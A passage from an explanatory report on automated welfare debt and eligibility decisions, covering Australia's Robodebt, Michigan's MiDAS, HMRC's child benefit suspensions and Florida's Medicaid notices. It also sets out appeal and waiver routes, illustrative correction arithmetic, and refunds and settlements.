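More senior officials could change the process for everyone. Karen Harfield, who managed customer compliance, told the commission that she knew by around September 2016 that averaging was affecting more recipients than intended, as The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports. That December another official, Tenille Collins, switched off automatic debts for people who had not replied, so DHS stopped treating silence as proof of a debt, at least for a time. Collins testified that her superior was furious to learn of the change, and that she believed the system went back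 to averaging some months later.

### Warnings from two compliance officers

A witness testifying under the pseudonym Craig Simpson was a compliance officer from May to December 2015, before DHS launched the online system. He and his colleagues noticed "clear and obvious examples" of incomes based on invalid assumptions. Simpson said that staff who raised concerns "were in essence told to shut up". Managers told them that officers were not responsible for the policy and should carry it out without questioning it.

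Simpson also described a spreadsheet that ranked officers by how many calls they made and how many debts they raised. He said he could count on one hand the cases in which he saw any sign of dishonesty, and that most people had made honest mistakes because the reporting system was so complicated. He left after about six months.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk that officers were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called a fraudulent act (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). If she was right, DHS was raising debts even when its own staff could see evidence that they were false, which is more serious than a shortage of information.

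In January 2017, after weeks of press reports about wrong debts, Campbell told staff by email that there had "been no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt". Taylor replied the next month, warning Campbell that she was being misled and describing "a very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

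The royal commission later agreed with Taylor on the central point. It described the claim that the system had not changed as a falsehood and listed five major differences from the earlier process. One was the automatic use of averaging when a recipient gave no acceptable alternative.

Policy officials foresaw the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, wrote that the proposed calculation was flawed because the law required officials to assess income by the fortnight. The Department of Human Services went ahead anyway, and Taylor and Simpson reported what happened.

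Some officials kept such concerns from the people who could have acted on them. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that both had engaged in corrupt conduct under its own Act, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offences. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Campbell and Musolino.

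Most of the people Robodebt targeted came under review after the public criticism. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission cites 681,292 reviews under a version of the scheme that started in early 2017, which DHS renamed Employment Income Confirmation. Services Australia, the department's successor, still lists it as a version of the same programme in its staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, while facing a court challenge.

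### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further by also using software to decide whether people had committed fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made many of these decisions without human involvement.

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. When the records differed, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, in some cases about benefits they had received years earlier. The questions included whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. If claimants did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find them guilty of fraud.

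A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and intent to deceive the agency. Failing to answer the questionnaire is poor evidence of an overpayment and even weaker evidence of intent, because the person may never have seen it. The penalty could be as much as four times the overpayment, on top of the overpayment itself, so a person accused of fraudulently obtaining $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

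Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a person's earnings for a three-month quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who had worked for one month and claimed in the next would then appear to be hiding wages. If so, the mechanism was the same as in the Australian example, but with a shorter period and a much larger penalty.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were not fraud. It then carried out a wider review and found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

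These percentages apply to fraud findings, not to all unemployment claims. Some people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. The lower error rate when staff took part suggests that they may have helped, but the two groups could have contained different kinds of cases. Staff involvement was still a weak safeguard, because the agency had wrongly accused more than two in five people in the group where staff took part.

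Dedyaev classifies welfare systems by who suffers the consequences of a false accusation. MiDAS was an instrument of control by this test, because a claimant had to pay or fight the charge while the agency risked little by making it. Dedyaev counts tens of thousands of people falsely accused and notes that it took a single administrative decision to activate the system and nine years to reverse it.

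### Child benefit and missing return flights

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. HMRC did this without first calculating a debt, and then asked the families to prove that they still qualified.

HMRC had tested the idea in 2024 by matching its child benefit records with the Home Office's airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. In the pilot, it also checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records early on, which show whether an employer is deducting UK tax from someone's wages. A parent currently on a UK payroll probably lives in the UK, even if the Home Office has no record of a flight home. HMRC dropped this early check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative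 attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* found that HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of decisions like this one.

Without the PAYE check, HMRC relied much more heavily on incomplete travel data. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported that the data missed people from Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin and crossed the border by land. The data could also miss a return through a British airport. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* described a father from Staines-upon-Thames who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of Heathrow and back into it. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return and asked him to complete a 12-page form.

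The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes another family, who had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. They received HMRC's letter in October 2025. A family that never travelled has no boarding pass or passport stamp to send, so it has to find other proof that it was at home two years earlier.

By October, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. At the end of that month, it had confirmed that more than 3,600 of them, or about 15%, were eligible, according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The number rose as more people proved their eligibility, and the National Audit Office later put it at over 8,000, roughly a third of those suspended. Whenever an agency waits for recipients to prove its mistakes, an early count of those mistakes will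 be too low.

The matches did identify many people who were ineligible for the benefit. HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated involved ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The fall from 54% to 38% is consistent with the loss of the PAYE check, which had removed many eligible families before HMRC contacted them.

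HMRC realised in mid-October that dropping the check had led it to target the wrong people. It restored the check for both new and existing cases and stopped suspending payments at the start of a case, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament (Tomlinson (2026), *Child Benefit*). HMRC also reinstated some payments automatically and let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone. These steps moved part of the work back to HMRC, since a parent whose job appeared in the tax records no longer had to send it information it already held.

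By the end of December, payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC had restarted some of these payments while enquiries were still open, so the figure is not a count of confirmed mistakes. By February 2026 it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise, and by April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

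HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends payments, and they can send their evidence online. A family that receives the letter and replies in time should no longer lose money because of a missing flight record. The PAYE check offers less protection to parents who are self-employed or out of work, because no employer reports wages for them. They still have to answer the letter, and if it goes to an old address, they may not learn about the enquiry until the payments stop.

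## What happens when a recipient asks for review or appeals

UK law gives parents no right to appeal when HMRC suspends their child benefit. The right to appeal begins when HMRC decides that a parent is not entitled to the benefit. The dispute then follows much the same route as in Australia and the US. The agency usually reviews its own decision, then a tribunal or hearing officer decides the case, and a court may rule on points of law.

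| Type of dispute | Internal review | Appeal | Higher court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Centrelink debt | Authorised review officer; no deadline for a debt | Administrative Review Tribunal, usually with a second review there if requested within 28 days | Federal Court, on law only; 28 days |
| UK: Universal Credit | Another official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP); one month | First-tier Tribunal; one month | Upper Tribunal, on law only and with permission |
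| US: Medicaid | Varies by state and is often informal | State hearing officer; up to 90 days | Usually a state court |
| US: Social Security overpayment | SSA employee who did not make the decision; 60 days | Administrative law judge, then SSA's Appeals Council; 60 days for each | Federal district court; 60 days |

People with a good reason can often get more time than these ordinary deadlines allow. Appeal bodies described as independent also differ in how separate they are from the agency. The UK's First-tier Tribunal is part of the courts service, whereas SSA employs the judges who hear appeals against its decisions.

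### Florida's Medicaid notices

The time limits run from a notice, so a recipient who can't tell what the agency decided may use up the time finding out. This happened in Florida, which began rechecking everyone on Medicaid in April 2023, after a pandemic rule against removing people ended. That August, several families sued over the letters that ended their coverage. The case became a class action for nearly 500,000 people whose income the state had found too high, and whose letters did not include the income counted or the limit applied.

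One plaintiff was A.V., a one-year-old. The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026) includes the figures behind the termination of her Medicaid coverage.

| | Used by the state | According to the family |
|---|---|---|
| People in the household | 6 | 8 |
| Monthly income limit | $4,868 | $6,110 |
| Monthly income | $6,456.99 | $4,727.10 |

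Correcting the household size alone would not have saved her coverage, because $6,456.99 is also above the limit for eight people. But if the income the family reported was right, she qualified even in a household of six. Her parents therefore most needed to see the income figure, but the notice contained none of these numbers. At the trial, one of the state's Medicaid policy officials could not explain the decision without an internal screen that recipients cannot open.

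*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) describes how the family tried to find out why A.V. had lost coverage. Its writers work for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case. A.V.'s mother waited on hold for more than an hour without reaching anyone, and her father had no more success. The family didn't learn that the state might have left people out of the household until they had lawyers. The state later ended A.V.'s coverage again because of the same error.

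Florida argued that its letters did not need to contain such details because the public is presumed to know the law and recipients could ask the call centre or a local office for more information, according to Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026). In April 2024, however, the call centre blocked 744,000 calls before they reached the queue for an agent, or 53.9% of all requests to speak to one. Nearly a third of the calls that joined the queue ended before anyone answered. Only about three in ten requests led to a conversation, though many of the calls must have come from the same people trying again.

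Reaching an agent did not always help. Chianne D., the mother after whom the case is named, received an 11-page notice with eight sections on health benefits. One section listed her newborn son as ineligible, and another, several pages later, listed him as still eligible. An agent read the notice and wrongly told her that the baby was losing coverage. When the software moved people into another programme, Medically Needy, it also deleted the screen that explained the termination, so agents had to work out the reason themselves.

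In January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida barred the state from ending class members' Medicaid coverage because of their income until it fixed the notices (*Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, 2026). At the appeal hearing in August, the state's lawyer said due process required the notices to include only the intended action, its date and a reason. Judge Barbara Lagoa asked how she would know what to challenge without the income figure, according to WLRN's *Judges grill DeSantis administration attorney over Medicaid termination letters* (2026). Judge Adalberto Jordan suggested that the letters could have directed people to a website where they could enter their income and family size to see whether they qualified.

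The appeals court upheld the ruling in November. Lagoa wrote that someone told only that their income is too high "does not know what objection to make", because they cannot tell whether the state used the wrong income, household, Medicaid category or limit. Florida must now say who is losing coverage and why, and give the household size and income it counted. It must also identify the person's previous eligibility category, explain any change of category, and provide enough information for the person to work out which limits applied. Florida had complained that this forced it to show its math. Lagoa answered that the order did not make every agency reproduce every internal calculation. The order also leaves the design of the letters to the state.

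Florida's lawyers had said for years that fixing the notices would be difficult and costly, but the state sent nearly a million corrected ones within months of the order. It had a strong reason to hurry because the appeals court had refused to put the order on hold. The state had to send people without coverage corrected notices by 1 May or reinstate them, according to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*. The Florida Trib's *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) reported in July that the state had still not permanently repaired the system that produces the notices.

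The new notices are clearer, but their information is not always correct, according to Lynn Hearn, legal director of the Florida Health Justice Project, which represents the families. Families can now see an error and object to it. Hearn thinks the clearer notices may be leading more people to appeal. She also said the state's appeals office had serious problems, and that people were waiting too long for the evidence they needed for their hearings.

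### Internal review

If the woman with the false $5,850 debt asks Centrelink for an internal review, an authorised review officer who took no part in the original decision looks at her file and any documents she sends. With her 13 payslips, the officer can calculate the debt by hand or rerun the software with the true amounts, and either method gives a debt of zero.

A recipient who disputes a debt based on averaged income may not have the payslips to show what she earned. The review officer could then ask the employer for pay records or decide that an average does not prove the debt. But the officer works for the agency and usually follows its policy. If the policy accepts averaging when nothing better is available, the officer may uphold the debt. Internal review is therefore much better at correcting a mistyped wage than an unlawful method of calculation.

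The DWP calls its version mandatory reconsideration because a claimant generally has to go through it before appealing to the tribunal. The claimant explains what is wrong and can send new evidence, and an official looks at the decision again. In Florida, a supervisor reviews the case after the recipient asks for a hearing, and this review produces the department's fullest explanation of the decision. The appeals court criticised this sequence because a recipient needs the explanation to decide whether to ask for a hearing.

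Some people get the agency to correct a decision without using the official procedure. KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* reports that lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project said they could often restore an eligible person's coverage by contacting the state agency's general counsel. Two of the mothers who testified at the trial got their coverage back with the organisation's help. This suggests the state could correct at least some errors quickly once the right person looked at them. Most people who lost coverage did not know about this route.

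### What a tribunal can see and change

If the woman appeals, Centrelink has to give the tribunal the documents behind its decision, and she receives them too. She may then see for the first time that the software assigned $1,000 to every fortnight. The DWP has to send the tribunal and the claimant a written response with the relevant evidence. A Medicaid recipient has the right to examine the case file and the documents the agency will use at the hearing.

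Information about a debt can be very hard to get before the tribunal stage. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Accountability and justice* (2022), the final report of an Australian inquiry into Robodebt, devotes a chapter to people's experiences. When recipients rang Centrelink about a debt, it told them their information was not on file or gave answers that contradicted earlier ones. Freedom of information requests were often the only way for advocates to test whether a debt was valid. The blog post *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces the chapter.

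An Australian tribunal member has the same powers as the official who made the original decision, and can replace that decision with a new one. The software's result does not bind the member, who can apply the law to the 13 payslips and find no debt. Even without payslips, the woman has a good case, because her average income for the year does not prove the debt.

Tribunals sometimes leave the arithmetic to the agency. If a debt covers 60 fortnights and the benefit rates changed several times, the tribunal member may set the debt aside and send it back to the agency with an instruction to recalculate it from actual earnings. The agency then does this with its software, and the recipient has to check the result again. In the UK, the tribunal can also settle the disputed point, such as which rent figure to use, and leave the DWP to work out the payments.

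A US hearing officer can take new evidence and correct the household size or income, but usually has to apply the state's policy as it stands. An administrative law judge in a Social Security case considers the evidence anew and can hear the person testify. A decision in the recipient's favour still has to reach the payment system, and one Texas woman waited months for her Medicaid coverage after winning her hearing.

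The higher courts in the table mostly decide whether a tribunal or agency applied the law correctly. They are better placed to rule on whether averaging is lawful than on whether someone earned $400 or $600 in a particular fortnight, because they don't go through payslips. If they find an error, they usually send the case back for a new decision.

### Payments and collection during a dispute

A person who wins an appeal after a year may have gone without money or medical care in the meantime. Federal Medicaid rules reduce this risk. A state normally has to send notice at least ten days before it ends coverage, and if the person requests a hearing before the end date, coverage continues until the decision. However, the state may try to recover the cost of that care if the person loses, so someone who is unsure whether they qualify might reasonably decide not to risk it.

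Recipients can lose those ten days if the notice is unclear. WUSF's *Plaintiffs push back in fight over Florida's Medicaid unwinding* (2023) reports the families' lawyers' argument that people who could not understand Florida's letters decided not to appeal when they should have, or missed the chance to keep their coverage. The lawyers asked the court to reinstate everyone who had recently lost coverage. The state objected that this would disrupt the cases of millions of people, and that it could not change how it ran a multibillion-dollar programme overnight.

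Morales Howard later decided that people who had lost coverage would receive a new notice and could ask for a hearing, with temporary coverage until the decision. She did not order the state to reinstate everyone, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). Her arrangement depends on the appeals office, and Hearn said in November that people were not receiving the coverage they were owed while they waited.

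Agencies differ in whether they collect a disputed debt while a review is pending. SSA does not start withholding money if the person asks for a reconsideration or a waiver within 30 days of the notice, and it stops withholding if the request comes later. But if SSA refuses a waiver, it can begin collecting even if the person appeals the refusal. In the UK, the regulations do not automatically suspend deductions from Universal Credit when a claimant disputes an overpayment, so the claimant has to ask the DWP to suspend them.

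In Australia, the disability pensioner with a brain injury whose case the Senate committee cited kept getting calls demanding that she start repaying, despite an agreed pause. Her case was already under review, and Centrelink staff confirmed that her record included an instruction to pause recovery. When the Welfare Rights and Advocacy Service asked about the calls, staff first said they were probably a scam and told her to ignore them. After two more calls, staff said that the computer was making the calls and that these "can't be overridden". The most staff could do was reduce the amount she had to repay.

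The account is the advocacy service's recollection of what staff told it about one client, so it does not show how often such calls happened or whether someone more senior could have stopped them. Still, staff had confirmed that the pause was on her record, and the software that started the calls apparently either did not check the record or did not act on the pause, so a pause that is only a note for other officials will not stop automated collection.

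Calls like these can also end a dispute the recipient might have won. One person told the committee they had felt "dejected, beaten" and paid the full amount to get it over with. Another had already repaid two debts, about $300 in total, when she got a call about at least $700 more, and said she could not go through it again. An agency's records would show money recovered in both cases, whether or not the debts were correct.

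### Appeals and waivers

Recipients can appeal to dispute a debt, or request a waiver so that the agency does not collect it. They often need to do both. The woman who forgot to declare $1,000 in each of two fortnights while on benefit owes $900, but averaging produces a demand for $6,350. An appeal should remove the false $5,450. It cannot remove the other $900, because she was overpaid that amount, but she could ask for a waiver of it.

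A waiver of the whole $6,350 would leave the false figure on her file, and if the agency refused the waiver, she would have to repay $5,450 she never owed. Someone who believes the figure is wrong should therefore dispute it, even if a waiver looks easier.

US Social Security rules keep the two requests separate. A person who believes that there was no overpayment, or that the amount is wrong, has 60 days to request reconsideration. A request for a waiver has no deadline. To qualify, the person must have been without fault in causing the overpayment. They must also show that repaying would leave them unable to meet ordinary living costs, or that collecting the money would be unfair for another reason. A mistake by SSA is not enough by itself, because SSA also considers whether the person should have realised that the payments were too high. Before refusing a waiver, SSA must offer a personal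 conference where the person can explain their circumstances.

Waivers have no deadline, which is generous but can lead people to make the wrong request. Someone who reads the notice after four months may assume it is too late to appeal and ask for a waiver instead. SSA will then examine whether they were at fault and what they can afford, while the calculation that produced the debt may go unchallenged.

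Delay became more expensive in April 2025, when SSA set the default withholding rate for new overpayments of retirement and disability benefits at 50%. The rate had been 10% for about a year before that spring. A person receiving $1,600 a month would lose $800 a month at the new rate instead of $160, unless they agreed on a lower amount with SSA or made a request that stopped collection.

Universal Credit is harsher towards people the DWP has overpaid by mistake. The DWP can legally recover any overpayment, including one its own staff caused. Suppose a claimant correctly reports a rent of £500 a month, an official enters £650, and the DWP pays £150 too much for ten months. The claimant owes £1,500. If the DWP demands £1,800 because it counted two extra months, an appeal can remove the extra £300. But the claimant cannot win an appeal against the £1,500 by proving that the official mistyped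 the rent.

The remaining option is a waiver, which the DWP grants at its discretion. In 2023, in *R (K)*, the High Court held that the DWP had acted unlawfully when it refused to waive about £8,600. The department had caused the overpayment and had assured K that she was entitled to the money. A court can therefore limit the DWP's discretion, but K had to bring a judicial review, and a claimant who received no such assurance would have a weaker case.

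Australian law is more lenient on this point. Centrelink usually has to waive a debt that results solely from the government's administrative error if the person received the money in good faith. A recipient who also reported something late may lose this protection, because the government's error must be the only cause of the debt.

### From 1,000 wrong debts to 36 corrections

Even a fair tribunal can correct only the cases that reach it. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 wrong debts. Eighty per cent of the people who receive a notice understand it, 10% of those challenge the debt, 75% of the challengers persist until someone decides the case, and 60% of those win. The number of corrected debts is:

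1,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 36

Of the 1,000 people with wrong debts, 800 understand the notice, 80 challenge the debt, 60 get a decision and 36 win. Appeals correct 3.6% of the wrong debts, even though the tribunal finds for most of the people whose cases it decides.

These percentages are invented, but they can be used to compare possible reforms. Each row below changes one stage and leaves the rest alone.

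| Change | Wrong debts corrected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 |
| Everyone understands the notice | 45 |
| Nobody who challenges a debt gives up | 48 |
| The tribunal corrects every wrong debt it sees | 60 |
| Twice as many people challenge | 72 |

A tribunal that never made a mistake would still correct only 60 debts. Getting another 10% of people to challenge would do more, because the largest loss occurs between understanding a notice and disputing it. In practice, the stages affect each other. Clear notices could bring in more appeals, and the resulting backlog could make more people give up. If that cut the share who persisted from 75% to 60%, the agency would be back at 36 corrections. Something like this could happen in Florida if the appeals office does not catch up.

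Robodebt affected too many people for ordinary appeals to have corrected most of its errors. It raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to a summary of *Accountability and justice*. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced in 2024, dealt with 2,699 welfare debt appeals in 2016–17. At that pace, four years of appeals would have covered about 10,800 people, or 2.5% of those with illegitimate debts, even if every appeal had been about Robodebt. The tribunal might have heard more cases if more people had appealed, but correcting most of the debts would have required many times its usual caseload.

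### What reversal rates leave out

The tribunal changed 1,092 (about 40%) of those 2,699 decisions, setting aside 960 and varying 132. Most of these appeals predate the tribunal's first Robodebt cases, so the figure mainly describes older kinds of Centrelink debt. It also counts a cancelled debt the same as one reduced by a few dollars.

In the UK, claimants won roughly 60% of the benefit appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing in the years up to 2024–25, and around two-thirds of those about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, according to the Ministry of Justice's quarterly statistics. In the US, the Social Security Administration has in recent years approved about 15% of disability claims at reconsideration, and its judges have approved about half of the claims they heard. Neither country's figures measure automated decisions separately. Many of these disputes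 also depend on medical judgement, on which two careful people can disagree, unlike a dispute over how much someone earned in a fortnight, which should have one right answer.

A reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose the agency raises 10,000 debts, including the 1,000 wrong ones in the example, so its true error rate is 10%. As before, 60 people with wrong debts reach the tribunal and 36 of them win. Another 45 people with correct debts also appeal, and all of them lose. The tribunal therefore reverses 36 of 105 decisions, or 34%.

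A second agency might get 3,000 of its 10,000 debts wrong but send much vaguer notices, so that again only 60 people with wrong debts reach the tribunal. If 36 of them win, and 45 people with correct debts appeal and lose, the reversal rate is still 34%, even though this agency makes three times as many mistakes as the first.

Clearer notices could even make an agency look worse by raising the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. People who can see that the agency used the right income and limit have less reason to appeal. If only 9 people in the first example appealed against correct debts, instead of 45, the tribunal would reverse 36 of 69 decisions, or 52%, although the agency was no less accurate than before.

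Settlements and withdrawals also affect the rate. The DWP can change a decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, which ends the appeal if the claimant gets everything they could have won. This removes some of the strongest cases from the hearing statistics, which also leave out people with good cases who give up. The rate therefore depends on which cases are counted, as in Australian home care, where the same review figures gave a rate of 22% or 59%.

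Governments can make the overturn rate look lower by dividing by all decisions instead of by appeals heard. UK ministers said around 2020 that claimants had appealed against about 10% of all PIP decisions and that tribunals had overturned about 5%. These figures are consistent with claimants winning around two-thirds of hearings. The 5% is not an error rate either, because it counts every unappealed decision as correct. In the example of 1,000 wrong debts among 10,000, the same method would give an error rate of 0.36% instead of 10%.

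Florida tried a similar argument at trial, describing the wrongful terminations in the mothers' testimony as four cases out of four million. Those four were only the cases the plaintiffs had brought to court. Morales Howard had heard how staff and software made the decisions, and she concluded that there was a significant risk of error throughout the process.

Estimating the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody disputed. Michigan's unemployment agency did this when it reviewed its automated fraud findings. Australia's first Senate inquiry into Robodebt could not get a good estimate, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). The Department of Human Services did not accept that a letter was an error if the recipient answered it and turned out to owe nothing. It told the committee that the system was designed to work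 this way.

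## How a correction in one case reaches everyone affected

When the woman with the false $5,850 debt wins her appeal, the tribunal reduces only her debt to zero. The software still averages everyone else's income, so the next person with uneven earnings gets the same kind of letter.

In an ordinary appeal, nobody is responsible for finding other people affected by the same error. The tribunal decides the case in front of it and cannot see the agency's other files. The official who carries out the decision corrects only that one record. The agency could search its database for debts calculated in the same way, but it would then have to cancel them or refund what people have already paid.

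How far a ruling reaches also depends on who made it. In the UK, the DWP must follow the Upper Tribunal's interpretation of the law in later cases, but a First-tier Tribunal decision settles only that claimant's case. An agency can let one claimant keep their money and still apply the same rule to others. If it loses at the lower level, it can avoid a binding ruling by not appealing. If a claimant goes to court, it can cancel the debt before the hearing, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

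### Robodebt's defeats at the tribunal

In 2016, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal began rejecting debts based on income averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, did so in several cases in 2017. The Department of Human Services (DHS) did not appeal against his rulings to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions. The first level did not normally publish decisions about social security, so other recipients and their advisers had little chance of finding his rulings.

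Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The volume was a real obstacle, at about 33 decisions per person on top of their other work, but a few people could have picked out the rulings that rejected the department's method and sent them to someone with the power to change it. Bundy also had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging, and had assumed that others had resolved the problem.

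DHS also had a financial reason to treat each defeat as a single case. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the new debts. Dedyaev sees a general pattern in which an agency can count the money it recovers and report it within a budget cycle, but can't easily count the hardship it avoids by leaving people alone.

The royal commission recommended that both departments set up systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-level social security decisions that involve important points of law. The 2024 Act that created the Administrative Review Tribunal requires such decisions to be published. Publication helps people who appeal later find the argument, but it doesn't help those who paid a similar debt and never appealed.

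### The court case that ended averaging

Two clients of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. One of them, Madeleine Masterton, had a debt of about $4,000. DHS recalculated it as zero, so she had no debt left to dispute, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging.

DHS had demanded about $2,750 from the second client, Deanna Amato, and taken her tax refund. It cancelled her debt too and returned the money, but her case continued. On 27 November 2019, the Commonwealth agreed to court orders declaring that it had not validly demanded the debt, because averaged income did not prove that she owed it. The orders concerned only Amato, and there was no trial.

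By then the government had already decided to stop relying on averages alone. Its Solicitor-General had advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the government announced the change on 19 November, five years after David Mason's warning. The announcement protected people from new debts of this kind but did not return any money. The government promised refunds on 29 May 2020, after lawyers had started a class action on behalf of everyone affected.

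### Refunds, interest and compensation

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the most recent settlement, the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion. It had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 people. The payments that followed serve different purposes.

| Step | Amount | What it did |
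|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of uncollected debts | About $1.01 billion | Ended demands for money people had never owed or paid |
| Refunds, from 2020 | $751 million | Returned money the Commonwealth had taken |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | $112 million | Paid interest on that money, and legal costs |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | Up to $475 million | Compensates people for harm |
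| Costs of the second settlement | Up to $73.5 million | Pays lawyers and administrators |

Figures for the cost of Robodebt can mislead when they include cancelled debts, which the government never collected. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which is roughly the total of the five amounts in the table. The largest of those amounts is the cancelled debts. Without them, the government has paid or agreed to pay about $1.41 billion, more than half of it in refunds.

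The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement as interest, which is more exact than "compensation", the term used in news reports such as ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. The settlement came to less than $300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, even before legal costs. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the claim at that stage was that the Commonwealth had unjustly enriched itself or been negligent.

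The royal commission made a larger claim possible by releasing thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported an allegation of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. In September 2024, two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025 and signed it that September. In her press release *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland presented the $475 million as compensation for harm. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, without a trial of the misfeasance claim.

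### Who receives the second settlement

If the woman in the example paid the whole false debt of $5,850, she has already received a refund and a share of the interest, and can now choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without further proof. If she never paid, she can get $1,000, but only if she shows that the demand caused her a loss that qualifies for compensation.

If she forgot to declare two fortnights' earnings, she owes $900. If DHS took the full $6,350 before recalculating the debt, she can claim the $1,750. If it took only $500, she still owed more than she had paid, so she is in the group that has to show a loss.

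Suppose instead that she answered the first letter with her payslips and DHS used them to calculate the $900. She gets nothing from the settlement because DHS never used averaging to raise a debt against her, even though she may have spent weeks looking for those payslips. Five people in her position objected to being excluded. Beach understood their complaint but considered the exclusion fair. The exclusion fits a claim about unlawful debts, but it leaves out people who did what DHS asked.

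People with more serious losses can ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. If a Robodebt materially contributed to a person's death, some people who were close to that person can also claim under the settlement, but only if they have a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

Unlike the refunds, compensation from the second settlement goes only to people who registered. About 125,000 did, so more than 300,000 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts will receive none of this money. Notices about registering went out by post, email, text message and myGov, including some channels through which people had missed the original letters. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had not required registration, and that many affected people were too disadvantaged to realise they had to sign up. Any compensation left over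 goes back to the Commonwealth.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the period for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed payments. Someone whose debt dates from 2015 could therefore wait 13 years. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the payments will not count as income for people on benefits. But recipients must still tell Services Australia about changes in their savings, and those changes could affect their benefits.

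### Repairs in three other countries

In other places, a class action, a mass review, a change of regulations and a national redress scheme have extended corrections to people beyond those who appealed. The periods in the table start from an early public warning or legal challenge, or from the first known losses, so officials may have known about the problems earlier.

| Case | Warning | Wider repair | Time | Who had to act |
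|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Medicaid | 2019: families lose coverage after new software starts | Court finds the state liable in August 2024, with the remedy undecided that September | More than 5 years without a full remedy | A federal judge |
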